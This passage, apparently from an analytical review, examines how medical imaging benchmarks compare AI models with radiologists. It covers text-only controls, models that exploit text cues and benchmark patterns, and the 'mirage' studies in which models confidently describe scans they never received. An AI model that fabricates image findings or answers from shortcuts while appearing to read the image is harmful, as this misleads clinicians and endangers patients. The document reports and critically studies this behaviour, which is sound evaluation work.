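Suh and colleagues found the same dependence on text. All their models did better on cases from 2016 onwards, which have longer descriptions, while the human readers did equally well on older and newer cases. The smallest effect was an odds ratio of 3.2, which would raise a model's accuracy from 45% to 72%, for example. A model's reported score on the NEJM Image Challenge therefore means little without the years of the cases and the amount of text.

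### Hard for doctors or hard for models

RadLE's organisers chose difficult cases, but a case's difficulty can differ between radiologists and models. The two radiologists who selected the cases included only those that both had encountered in the previous five years. This favours diseases that a working radiologist has a fair chance of recognising, without giving models a similar advantage.

In the NEJM study, by contrast, the best model, Claude, still scored 86.5% on the cases that fewer than 40% of respondents answered correctly. Many of these cases involve rare diseases that few doctors have seen but that textbooks describe well, and models are trained on far more textbooks than any doctor has read.

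MedThinkVQA, the Eurorad benchmark by Yao and colleagues, excludes questions that text-only models found easy, which lowers the scores of similar models more than those of doctors. Two clinicians scored 77% on 96 of its questions (95% interval about 68% to 84%), and the best model scored 57.2% on all 720. Because of the exclusions, the 20-point gap probably overstates the clinicians' lead on ordinary Eurorad cases. The comparison is still useful because the clinicians had a history and five options, as the models did, and scored higher.

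The effect of keeping cases private is harder to assess. RadLE's cases are private and the NEJM's are public, so models may have scored higher on the NEJM cases because they had seen them in training. But the difference in question format can account for the whole gap in the models' scores, and no one has tested a model on the same type of question from both sources. The effect of contamination could be anything from negligible to considerable.

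### Conference quizzes and examinations

Radiologists at the RSNA's annual meeting can take a "Case of the Day" quiz. Morton's *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day* describes a study of 95 questions from 2024 and 76 from 2023. OpenAI's o1 scored 59% on the 2024 set, Gemini 1.5 Pro 36% and Meta's Llama 3.2 90B 33%. Two senior radiologists scored 58% and 66%. On the 2023 set, o1 scored 62% and the older GPT-4 43%.

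The study describes o1 as comparable to the radiologists. The model got one more question right than the first radiologist and seven fewer than the second. With 95 questions, the 95% interval for o1's accuracy runs from 49% to 68%, so the data are also consistent with a model clearly worse than both radiologists or slightly better than both.

These radiologists scored about 20 points lower than those tested on RadLE. The quiz questions are meant to challenge radiologists, and some cover subspecialties that a given reader rarely practises. AuntMinnie's *GPT-4V flops on RSNA ‘Case of the Day’ questions* describes an earlier study of GPT-4V on the same quiz, in which radiologists scored 59% on questions that needed the image and 76% on those that did not. Seeing GPT-4V's answers made no measurable difference to the radiologists' accuracy.

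The American College of Radiology sets an annual in-training examination for residents. Huang, Samvelian and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Performance of Seven Mainstream Large Language Models*, gave five multimodal models the 106 questions from 2022. Overall scores ranged from 65.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 76.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. In an earlier study they cite, residents in their second year after medical school scored 52.8% on this examination and those in their third year 61.9%.

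All five models beat the junior residents, but 42 of the 106 questions had no image. The models scored 88–95% on those and only 47–64% on the 64 with images. Huang and colleagues do not report the residents' scores separately for the two kinds of question. If the residents did about equally well on both, some of the models would have scored below the third-year residents on the image questions but above them overall. Huang and colleagues also cite a smaller gap for GPT-4o on Japan's national medical examination, where it got 80.4% of the image questions right and scored 11.8 points higher on the text questions.

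### Pass marks and a vendor's mock examination

Some claims compare a model with an examination's pass mark instead of with people. British radiologists must pass examinations for the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists (FRCR). The real papers are secret, so Harrison.ai, an Australian company that sells radiology software, built imitations to test its own model, Harrison.Rad 1.5. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. All the results come from the company, which also chose the cases, the marking and the settings for its competitors' models.

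The main test imitates the FRCR's current short-case paper. It has 16 sheets, each with 25 abnormal radiographs. The model being tested describes each radiograph, and a language model awards the description up to five marks. The pass mark follows the Angoff method, which is common in professional examinations. Each examiner estimates how many marks a barely competent candidate would earn on each case, and the pass mark is the average of the examiners' totals. If they expected three marks on 20 cases and two on the other five, the pass mark would be 70 out of 125.

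Harrison.ai's estimated pass marks averaged 73.2. The strongest version of its system, which can also use the company's other models, passed 10 of the 16 sheets. The basic version passed eight, and GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 passed none. The company's own radiologists checked some of the pass marks and put them much lower, at around 50%, or about 62 marks. GPT-5.4 averaged 44.6, so it would still usually have failed.

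The test settings probably lowered the competitors' scores. The testers switched off GPT-5.4's reasoning and limited Claude to 100 tokens per answer, perhaps 75 words, while Harrison.ai's model was allowed 300. On 13,390 multiple-choice diagnosis questions, where a short answer is enough, GPT-5.4 scored 77.6%, only 4.4 points behind Harrison.Rad 1.5. Specialised training may well help a model to describe a radiograph, but we can't tell from this comparison how much it helps.

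No radiologist sat the mock papers. The closest comparison with humans uses an imitation of the older rapid-reporting paper, which the College retired in 2025 and which required 54 of 60 marks to pass. Harrison.Rad 1.5 passed 24.3% of the 70 sheets. According to the company's report, 40–59% of human candidates pass this examination at the first attempt. If the imitation is as hard as the original, the average candidate would be more likely than the model to pass.

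Even a clear pass would show only that a model had met the minimum standard on one paper. The FRCR also includes in-person exams, and a pass mark does not indicate how the average qualified radiologist would have scored.

### What a fair comparison needs

Models and doctors should get the same material, but in some published comparisons they do not. ReachMD's *Examining LLM Assistance in Brain Tumor MRI Interpretation* (2026) describes a study of 127 brain tumours in which two models and five human readers saw the same slide of MRI images. The models also got a structured radiology report, so they did not have to find the tumour's features themselves. Besides the images, the readers got only the patient's age and sex.

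A test can favour one side even when the model and the doctors receive the same material. In *Visual-textual integration in LLMs for medical diagnosis*, which used mostly clinical photographs, GPT-4o led the physicians by 31 points when both had only text, 70.8% to 39.5%. With the images added, its lead shrank to 6 points, 84.5% to 78.8%. A test with long vignettes and uninformative images would therefore tend to favour the model. Testers should choose inputs that match the work they want to draw conclusions about. For a radiologist, that usually means a brief history and the whole scan, which few benchmarks provide.

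The results also depend on whether doctors can use reference material. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* compared GPT-4V with physicians on 207 NEJM questions. GPT-4V did better than physicians working from memory, but physicians who could look things up did better than GPT-4V, especially on hard questions. Doctors look things up in practice, so the second comparison is closer to the choice a hospital faces.

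In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the models may have had the advantage instead. The human readers could not use outside references, but the models ran in ordinary chat interfaces, some of which can search the web. Given only the images, o4-mini-high scored 91.5%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.0% and Claude 4 Opus 54.0%. o4-mini-high may have led because it interprets images exceptionally well or because it found the published answers online.

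Time limits should also be comparable. A radiologist who reads 50 cases at the end of a shift performs below their best, as does a model with its reasoning switched off. Testers should report how long the doctors had and which reasoning setting and answer length the model was given.

The doctors compared with a model should specialize in the kind of case being tested. An internist is a poor substitute for a radiologist when reading a CT scan, and a chest radiologist may be a poor choice for reading images of a child's hip. The 200 cases used by Zhou and colleagues span 21 specialties, so no single doctor could be an expert in all of them. A fairer test would send each case to a specialist in the relevant field, as a hospital would.

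Finally, studies should publish each reader's results. RadLE reports only the average of its four radiologists and the average of its four trainees, who could range from beginners to people about to qualify. Suppose the four radiologists had scored 95%, 92%, 85% and 60%. Their average would be 83%, but a model that scored 70% would have beaten one of them. Small groups also make the average uncertain. If radiologists' true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of four has a standard error of 5 points, and adding more cases does not reduce it. RadLE 2.0 found that the radiologists scored higher than the models, but how well this result applies to other radiologists depends on how many took part and how much their scores differed.

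## Asking the questions without the images

A model can match doctors on a set of case-based questions without using the scans. The standard check is to rerun the benchmark without the images, which is called a text-only control. If the score stays well above chance, the text must contain much of the information needed to answer the questions.

### Two ways to remove an image

The tester can send exactly the same text without the image and not tell the model that anything is missing. For the 34-year-old, the tester would still ask which diagnosis is most likely "given the history and the radiograph". Alternatively, the tester can tell the model that the image is missing and ask it to guess.

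Silent removal also tests whether the model notices that the image is missing. The right response is to point this out, but marking software usually counts that as a wrong answer. Suppose a model declines 400 of 1,000 questions and gets 360 of the other 600 right. Its text-only accuracy is 36%, although it was right on 60% of the questions it attempted. A builder who saw only the 36% would overestimate how much the questions depend on their images. Testers should therefore report how often the model declined. They can also avoid many of these refusals by asking the model to guess.

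Models respond very differently when the image is missing. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked several models whether a chest radiograph showed a particular finding, then removed the radiograph. Gemma-4-26B declined every question. Qwen3-VL-32B still gave 64% of the answers it had got right with the radiograph, and MedGemma-1.5-4B answered "no" more than 90% of the time. How much accuracy falls without the image therefore depends partly on whether a model declines to answer or still gives an answer.

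Some testers replace the image with a blank one. When *OpenMedReason* (2026) did this with five models, accuracy fell by roughly 25% for each, and a score for the quality of their written reasoning fell by 30–51%. A blank image is convenient when the software requires an attachment, but the model may respond as if it were a real scan that shows nothing wrong.

### Describing images that nobody sent

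The best-known study of silent removal is *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026), which uses "mirage" to mean a confident description of an image that the model never received. To measure how often this happens, the researchers wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, such as chest radiographs, birds and handwritten notes, and sent them to models without images. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Adding a routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

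The answers can be detailed. When asked about a chest X-ray, GPT-5 wrote a report in the usual format, describing clear lungs and a heart of normal size. When the question was which tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle and described its branching fibres.

The 60% figure covers slightly more than the definition does. GPT-5 judged the answers and was told to check only whether each one mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty, so a confident answer that didn't describe an image would also have counted as a mirage. The figure is best read as how often models gave no sign that anything was wrong.

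Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, repeated part of this work with newer models, including one case that happens to resemble our invented patient. The prompt stated that one image was attached, gave the person's age, sex and race, and asked for a diagnosis from a chest X-ray, but it included no X-ray or history. For a 32-year-old Black man, GPT-5.4 named sarcoidosis in 77 of 100 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 43. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined every time. For a white man of the same age, GPT-5.4's most common answer was a collapsed lung.

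Sarcoidosis is more common among Black Americans, so Vohra could not tell whether GPT-5.4 was showing bias or using a reasonable estimate of how common the disease is. Either way, a vignette's first few words can be enough to suggest the expected answer.

Vohra's results also show that the outcome of this control can depend on the prompt's wording and on how responses are scored. When a 65-year-old white man asked about a "skin mole", Claude diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 runs. In 62 of those, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that the image was missing but still filled in the diagnosis field. A tester could count these 62 runs as refusals or as answers, depending on whether they read only the reasoning or only the diagnosis. Changing "skin mole" to "skin lesion" made Claude decline all 100 times.

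### Why models answer anyway

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the behaviour to training. A model normally learns by predicting the right answer A from a question Q and an image V, and training penalises it for the uncertainty that remains. The lowest average penalty is H(A|Q,V) for a model that uses the image and H(A|Q) for one that ignores it, where H measures uncertainty. The difference is

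H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V) = I(A;V|Q)

How much information an image adds depends on how uncertain the diagnosis is once the question is known. Suppose only two diseases are possible. An image that identifies the disease with certainty removes one bit of uncertainty if the text makes the two equally likely, but only 0.29 bits if the text already makes one of them 95% likely. In the second case, training does little to teach the model to use the image.

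Ordinary training data also contain no questions with missing images, so the model never learns to decline them. Ahmed and colleagues added examples with blank or unrelated images, for which the correct response was to decline. Across 15 training runs on ten base models, the mirage rate fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. After this training, however, some models also declined questions with valid images. In four runs of one model, it declined 3.5% to 25% of them.

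### Comparing the scores with and without images

Asadi and colleagues summarise the results of this control as a "mirage score", which is accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them. Across four models and six benchmarks, three of them medical, models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average without the images.

The ratio is hard to interpret because it gives credit for lucky guesses. A model that guesses at random without images and scores 30% with them has a ratio of 20/30, or 0.67, on five-option questions, even though everything it achieves beyond guessing comes from the images. Subtracting the guessing floor g from both scores corrects this:

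corrected ratio = (accuracy without images − g) / (accuracy with images − g)

MedXpertQA-MM is a set of 2,000 expert-level medical questions with images and five answer options. GPT-5.1 answered 65.5% correctly with the images and 43.85% (877 questions) without them, so it kept about two thirds of its accuracy (43.85/65.5, or 0.67). Random guessing would score 20%. Subtracting that from both scores shows that GPT-5.1 kept about half of its advantage over guessing (23.85/45.5, or 0.52).

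The table shows the same calculation for the three models whose counts the study reports. MicroVQA contains 1,042 five-option questions about microscope images.

| Benchmark and model | Without images | With images | Gain from images | Ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 21.6 points | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 16.7 points | 0.75 | 0.64 |
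| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 39.9 points | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 17.7 points | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 18.6 points | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 36.7 points | 0.47 | 0.25 |

These figures contradict one of the study's main claims, that every model's accuracy without images exceeded its gain from images on every benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro answered 758 of the 2,000 MedXpertQA-MM questions (37.9%) correctly without images and gained 39.9 percentage points with them. The claim is also false for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA. For the other two models, the claim holds on both benchmarks, even after subtracting the accuracy expected from guessing.

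Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest scores without images and the highest with them. This could be because it made better use of the images or because it declined to answer more often without them, and the total scores are consistent with both explanations.

The correction also matters for the third medical benchmark, VQA-RAD, where the study used 430 yes-or-no questions. A model that scored 70% with images and guessed at random without them would have a ratio of 0.71. This could partly explain why medical benchmarks had some of the highest ratios.

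The guessing floor can be higher or lower than one divided by the number of options. In *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026), two small models scored 21.9% without images on four-option questions, below the 25% expected by chance, because they kept choosing the same answer position. Their corrected ratios would be negative. In one part of the test by Lotfinia and colleagues, every finding asked about was present, and a language model that never received images scored 91.8%, mostly because it nearly always answered "yes". Test builders should therefore calculate the score of the best constant answer as well as that of a random guess.

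### How much the results vary

Benchmarks differ greatly in what share of their questions a model can answer from text alone. Wang and colleagues found that a panel of open models averaged 62.6% accuracy on six medical benchmarks when given both images and text, and 54.0% when given only the text. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 83% from clinical text alone, the same as with the radiograph added. Text-only scores on *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a set of CT and MRI questions, were close to chance.

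Removing the images can also affect two models differently on the same questions. *PathoJev* (2026) describes two pathology models that scored about 95% with images on a benchmark called PathVQA. Without images, the smaller model's score fell to 62.1%, while the larger model's fell only to 86.2%. The smaller model also answered 90 vignette questions from MedXpertQA, getting 25.6% right with images and 28.9% without. The difference is three questions, so the images may have had no effect.

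Testing one weak model is not enough to show that a question needs its image, and neither is asking people. Gu and colleagues removed the images from 175 NEJM questions that clinicians had agreed were impossible to answer without them, and models still scored well above chance.

### Lower scores when told to guess

Asadi and colleagues also compared removing the image silently with telling the model it had been removed. They gave GPT-5.1 the same questions with a notice that "the image has been removed for this question" and a request for its best guess. Its accuracy was lower with the notice than without it on MedXpertQA-MM, MicroVQA and MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions. On MMMU-Pro, the model scored higher without the notice in 23 of 30 subjects and lower in five.

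They infer that the model reasons cautiously from the text when it is explicitly guessing, and that it also uses hidden patterns in the benchmark when it answers as though an image were there. This is possible, but the experiment tested only one model and one wording. The added sentences also asked for a written reason, which might itself have affected the answers. Small changes to a prompt can matter, since merely naming the benchmark raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images.

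Builders often find questions that can be answered from the text alone by asking a model to guess. Whatever the explanation, this can miss some of them. Removing the images without telling the model can miss others because the model declines to answer. Running both tests takes little effort.

### The text-only model that beat the radiologists

An ordinary model may not have picked up a benchmark's quirks, so Asadi and colleagues trained one to learn them. They used ReXVQA (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a collection of about 696,000 four-option questions on chest radiographs. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters that can't process images, on 100,000 of the public questions and answers. Alibaba released the model about nine months before the benchmark appeared, so its earlier training data probably didn't include the questions.

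On test questions it had not trained on, this model outscored every leading multimodal model in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10 points. It also wrote explanations that described the radiographs, and some were indistinguishable from the benchmark's own explanations.

The radiologists were three residents, who answered questions on 200 cases and scored 65.7%, 69.7% and 77.3%. Their average was 70.9%, so the text-only model must have scored above about 81%. The residents had not practised on 100,000 questions in the same style, so we can learn much more about the questions from this result than about radiologists.

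GPT-4o wrote the questions from radiology reports, and nearly three quarters ask which finding is present or absent. This could create patterns in the answers. For example, radiologists routinely note that there is no collapsed lung. If GPT-4o often made "collapsed lung" the right answer to questions about absent findings, a model could learn to choose it without seeing a radiograph. Asadi and colleagues did not identify the actual patterns.

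The experiment also doesn't show that other models used the same patterns. MedGemma scored 83.2% on ReXVQA and may have achieved much of that by reading the radiographs, but the score doesn't prove it, because a model can do about as well without them. A useful follow-up would be to train one model on the same 100,000 questions with the images and another without them. The difference between their scores would show how much the images contribute once both models have learned the patterns.

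A builder with a large training set can run this stronger control on a single machine, as Asadi and colleagues did. A builder with only a few hundred cases could train on four fifths of them, test on the rest, and repeat until every case has been tested, but a model would learn only the most obvious patterns from so few.

### Removing the questions that text can answer

Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean for repairing a benchmark. The tester runs every model in the comparison without images, then deletes every question that any of them answered correctly. The tester can also train a text-only model, as with ReXVQA, and delete the questions it gets right. Finally, all the models answer the remaining questions with images.

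Yao and colleagues had already used a milder filter for MedThinkVQA, which removed a question only when all four text-only models in a group got it right. B-Clean removes a question if even one model gets it right, so it discards far more. With three models and without the optional step, it removed 74.3% of the questions in MedXpertQA-MM and 77.0% of those in MicroVQA.

| Model | MedXpertQA-MM, all 2,000 | MedXpertQA-MM, remaining 514 | MicroVQA, all 1,042 | MicroVQA, remaining 240 |
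|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 41.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 39.1% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 52.3% | 68.8% | 23.2% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places in the MedXpertQA-MM ranking after cleaning. Asadi and colleagues take changes like this as a sign that text had distorted the original order. But the new gap of two points amounts to about ten questions, so chance could easily have produced it.

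### What the filter does to the benchmark

Many of the deleted questions may not be answerable from text. A random guesser gets a five-option question wrong with probability 0.8, so three independent guessers all get it wrong with probability 0.8³, or 0.51. B-Clean would therefore delete 49% of the questions even if the text contained no clues. With ten guessers, it would delete 89%. Real models make many of the same guesses, so chance deletes fewer questions than these figures suggest, but the 74.3% is still not the share of questions that can be answered from text.

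Asking each question several times would reduce this waste. If the builder shuffles the options and deletes a question only when a model gets it right all three times, a model guessing at random would eliminate 0.8% of the questions, and three such models together would eliminate about 2.4%.

The filter also changes what a low score means. It keeps only questions that every tested model got wrong without the image, so a tested model that ignores the image and repeats its text-only answers will score zero rather than the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-5.1's 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA is below chance, but the model could still be reading some images correctly and repeating its wrong text-only answers on the other questions. Wang and colleagues built a cleaned set of 1,000 questions on which text-only accuracy is 5.2%. A score that far below chance would be hard to explain unless models'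 earlier mistakes had influenced which questions stayed.

A model that was not used in the filtering has an advantage on the cleaned set, because the filtering did not remove the questions that model can answer from text alone. Asadi and colleagues therefore warn against comparing it with the models that were used. This is a serious drawback for a public ranking, since adding a model means cleaning the benchmark again and retesting all the earlier models.

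Filtering also raises the share of questions with faulty answer keys. A text-only model that chooses the medically sensible answer will not match a wrong key, so the question tends to stay in the set. Suppose 50 of 1,000 keys are faulty, and the filter removes 75% of the sound questions but only half of the faulty ones. That leaves an average of 237.5 sound questions and 25 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 5% to 25/262.5, or about 9.5%. Clinicians should check the keys again after filtering, when there are fewer to check.

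Filtering distorts scores most when cases are ambiguous. In the invented group of 100 patients with the same cough and the same radiograph, 70 had sarcoidosis. If the text-only models always guess sarcoidosis, the filter removes those 70 patients and keeps the 30 with other diseases. A perfect reader would still answer "sarcoidosis" every time and would now score zero, while always answering "lymphoma" would score 50%. Readers would therefore score higher by rejecting the most likely diagnosis, even though nothing in the image supports doing so.

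For these reasons, it seems better to keep all the questions, mark those that models can answer from text, and report accuracy separately for marked and unmarked questions. The unmarked questions still have the problems described above, but readers can see how the score on them relates to the score on the whole set.

### Is using the history a fault?

Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images or that every high score is invalid, and they have not identified what happens inside a model when it produces a mirage. In Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*, Asadi describes models as "very good at interpreting images".

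One could also argue that a model shouldn't lose credit for using the history, since a good radiologist does the same. *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging* supports this. Three radiologists read CT scans from 84 people, 64 of whom had cancer, first without clinical information and again three months later with it. Their accuracy in detecting the original tumour rose from 77% to 87%. The least experienced reader improved the most, from 70% to 86%. However, some of the gain could come from having seen the scans before, and the 1997 experiment with plain radiographs, cited by Brady, found an improvement of only three points.

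The reply is right that a high text-only score is not in itself a fault in the model. For the version of the 34-year-old with nodules on the shins, sarcoidosis is a sensible answer with or without a radiograph. But the radiologists in the cancer study used the history to interpret a scan they had in front of them. Their use of it doesn't justify describing a scan the model never received, picking the longest option, or recalling the published case.

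The text-only control can't separate sound medical inference from these shortcuts, but giving doctors the same text would help. In the study of 129 public cases described earlier, GPT-4o did far better than residents when given only the history and options. Such a gap may only reflect the model's wider knowledge, but it gives the builder good reason to look for giveaways and contamination. When the doctors and the model both do well, the history probably contains the diagnosis, and the question is a poor test of image reading.

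A model that can answer without the image may still use the image when it is provided. If the history and the radiograph both point to sarcoidosis, removing the radiograph won't change the answer, even if the model had examined it carefully.

### Looking for mirages inside the model

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, June 2026) examined whether models produce mirages even when they have the image. It used two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, whose internal calculations researchers can inspect.

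The researchers first labelled the answers that the models gave with the image. An answer counted as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and as genuine if the model then said that it couldn't answer or was unsure. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that try to predict the label from the numbers inside the model while it processes the image and its answer. To stop the probes from relying on a question's topic, they used pairs of reworded questions about the same image whose answers had received opposite labels. For comparison, they also trained a classifier on the words of the answers alone.

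The table shows how often each method predicted the label correctly. Chance is 50%.

| Questions | Model | Probe | Words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | Ovis2.5-2B | 75.0% | 61.9% |
| VQA-RAD | Qwen3-VL-32B | 72.0% | 59.1% |
| MedXpertQA | Ovis2.5-2B | 68.0% | 66.7% |
| MedXpertQA | Qwen3-VL-32B | 57.2% | 45.5% |

At least on VQA-RAD, the probes detected something that could not be detected from the wording alone. The evidence is weaker for MedXpertQA, whose questions are closer to case-based ones. Only 18 paired examples came from Ovis on that dataset, and its probe barely beat the word-based classifier.

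Another type of probe reached 96–97% on VQA-RAD by comparing the model's internal numbers with and without the image. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the labels depend on whether the answers with and without the image were alike, and the probe's input included the processing of those answers.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text and ignores the image. In the other, it forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. They base this partly on how much the question text raised the model's probability of the correct answer, compared with asking only "What is the answer?" For Ovis, the text raised that probability on MedXpertQA but lowered it on VQA-RAD, where mirages were still common. If the second kind exists, rewriting a benchmark's text would not remove it. They present the distinction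 as a hypothesis, since their results are correlations and they did not alter the models' internal states to see whether the answers changed.

The mirage labels are the weakest part of the study. In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) object that a model can give the same answer with and without the image even when it has used the image, and that Ben-Levi and colleagues did not first check whether the answer with the image was correct. A model that guessed sarcoidosis from the 34-year-old's history and then confirmed it on the radiograph could receive the mirage label. Hao and Floresca instead degrade the image in steps until a model does no better than it would by always giving the same answer, and they count any answer given at that point as a mirage. This definition can also mislabel answers, because degradation that makes the images in most cases unusable can leave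 the one in question clear enough to answer from.

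## Changing the images and the options

Replacing an image with one that makes a different option correct is a more informative test than removing it. When the image is removed, a model may decline, guess or, as Asadi and colleagues found, describe a picture it never received, and none of these responses shows how the model uses an image when it has one. Suppose the tester swaps the 34-year-old's radiograph for one with a cavity, a hollow space, near the top of one lung. Cavities there are typical of tuberculosis and rare in sarcoidosis, so the best answer changes from sarcoidosis to tuberculosis while the text stays the same. A model that uses the radiograph should change its answer, whereas one that answers from the text will repeat "sarcoidosis".

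The swap works only if the two images look different and the text fits both diseases. A radiograph from a patient with lymphoma might look just like the original, so sarcoidosis would still be the best answer. If the text included negative tuberculosis tests, it would contradict the image with the cavity, and no answer would be clearly right.

### Scores with and without the images

In September 2025, Gu and colleagues at Microsoft Research ran a series of tests. They first removed the images from 743 NEJM questions and 1,141 questions from the medical journal JAMA, and in later tests they changed the answer options and the images.

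| Model | NEJM, with images | NEJM, without | JAMA, with images | JAMA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 84.8% | 74.9% |
| o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% | 66.5% | 80.5% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 69.9% | 68.9% |

Most of the JAMA questions evidently don't need their images. The second test suggests that GPT-4o's 30-point drop on the NEJM questions may come from declining to answer rather than from relying heavily on the images. It used 175 NEJM questions that clinicians had judged to need the image. GPT-4o's score fell from 46.3% to 3.4%, far below the 20% expected from guessing, because it often declined to answer. The low score is therefore no evidence that GPT-4o reads images better than the other models do.

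GPT-5 scored 66.3% on these 175 questions with the images and 37.7% without them. The 95% interval for the score without images is 31% to 45%, so luck doesn't explain it. The full text of one question is "What is the diagnosis?", and the options are carcinoid syndrome, dermatomyositis, endocarditis, lichen planus and porphyria. Without the image, three of the five models correctly chose dermatomyositis. They may have memorised the question, or they may have favoured dermatomyositis because it causes a distinctive rash, which makes it a natural subject for a picture quiz.

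Refusals also complicate a smaller study, *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues, November 2025). The researchers took 60 questions from an Italian medical examination that they judged to need the image, replaced each image with a blank placeholder, and ran each model ten times. They call this substitution, but a blank picture doesn't support any of the options, so the test is closer to removing the image.

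| Model | Real image | Blank placeholder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 88.0% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.7% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 55.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8% | 77.2% |

Felizzi and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's drop in score as the strongest evidence of reliance on the image, although they report that it came largely from refusals. With the real images, GPT-4o did no better than Claude or Gemini. The other three models' drops of 2 to 9 points are too small to rank them, because the 95% intervals extend about 7 to 11 points either side of each score. Some questions may not have needed the image. One described a skin growth's colour, rough surface and clear edges, and GPT-4o diagnosed it correctly without the image.

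For CaseScope, Zhang and colleagues asked about findings instead of diagnoses. For each of 195 pathology cases, models judged whether eight statements about the tissue were true, and half of them were. With the images, the four commercial models judged 83.2–93.2% of the statements correctly, 10.2 to 19.5 points more than with the text alone. The 28 models with downloadable weights had a median of 62.0%, and the images added a median of only 3.4 points.

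The commercial models scored 63.7–83.0% on the text alone, which is high for a test where guessing would score 50%. The true statements describe the patient's disease and the false ones mostly describe its look-alikes, so a model could probably do well by picking the statements that fit together. The gains from adding the images therefore show that the commercial models could detect some of the findings, but questions that ask for a diagnosis may not show the same gains.

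Zhang and colleagues also tested how different parts of the teaching cases affected the downloadable models' diagnoses. They counted a case as correct only if the model answered it correctly in all ten option orders. Keeping only the highest-magnification picture changed models' scores by between −7.1 and +2.1 points. Removing the one-line note on where the tissue came from lowered the score for 25 of the 28 models, by up to 9.4 points. For most of these models, removing the note had a larger effect than removing the other pictures. On published atlas cases with at least three pictures, the two changes had about the same effect.

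### Reordering and replacing the options

In their third test, Gu and colleagues shuffled the options of the 175 questions. When the models had no images, shuffling lowered GPT-5's score from 37.7% to 32.0%, o3's from 37.7% to 31.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 37.1% to 33.1%, while o4-mini's stayed at 33.7%. They infer that models rely on the position and format of the options when they have no image.

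The evidence for this is thin. Without the images, shuffling the options lowered GPT-5's score by ten questions. With the images, shuffling raised it by eight, which Gu and colleagues think may be random variation, so the fall could be random too. Even after the shuffle, GPT-5's score without the images was 12 points above guessing, so the order of the options explains at most about a third of its original advantage. The test also doesn't rule out memorisation, because a model that has memorised the answer "dermatomyositis" can find it in any position.

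Testing each option in every position gives a clearer result. When Zhang and colleagues rotated the ten options in CaseScope, the downloadable models gave the same diagnosis across all ten orders in only 0.2% to 21.8% of cases. Order clearly affected their answers, but the models may still have used the images, since a model that rates two diseases almost equally could choose whichever comes first.

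The fourth Microsoft test replaced some of the distractors with options drawn from other NEJM questions. The table shows GPT-5's accuracy.

| Distractors replaced | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the image | 37.7% | 33.1% | 29.2% | 24.3% | 20.0% |
| With the image | 66.3% | 69.7% | 73.7% | 86.3% | 90.9% |

Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell to chance once all four distractors were replaced, so the original distractors must have helped it find the answer. It could have memorized the questions, because one as short as "What is the diagnosis?" can be recognized only by its options. Or the original distractors may all have resembled the right answer, making it stand out as the disease most like the others.

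Gu and colleagues suggest that accuracy with the image rose because the task was easier and the models tend to eliminate options. Irrelevant distractors would make the question easier for anyone. If the 34-year-old's options were sarcoidosis, gallstones, psoriasis, glaucoma and a torn ligament, a reader who could tell only that the image was a chest radiograph could correctly choose sarcoidosis.

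The last column is also good evidence that GPT-5 uses images. With identical options, it was right 20% of the time without the image and 91% with it. This shows only that GPT-5 could match an image to a broad type of disease, which is much easier than telling sarcoidosis from lymphoma.

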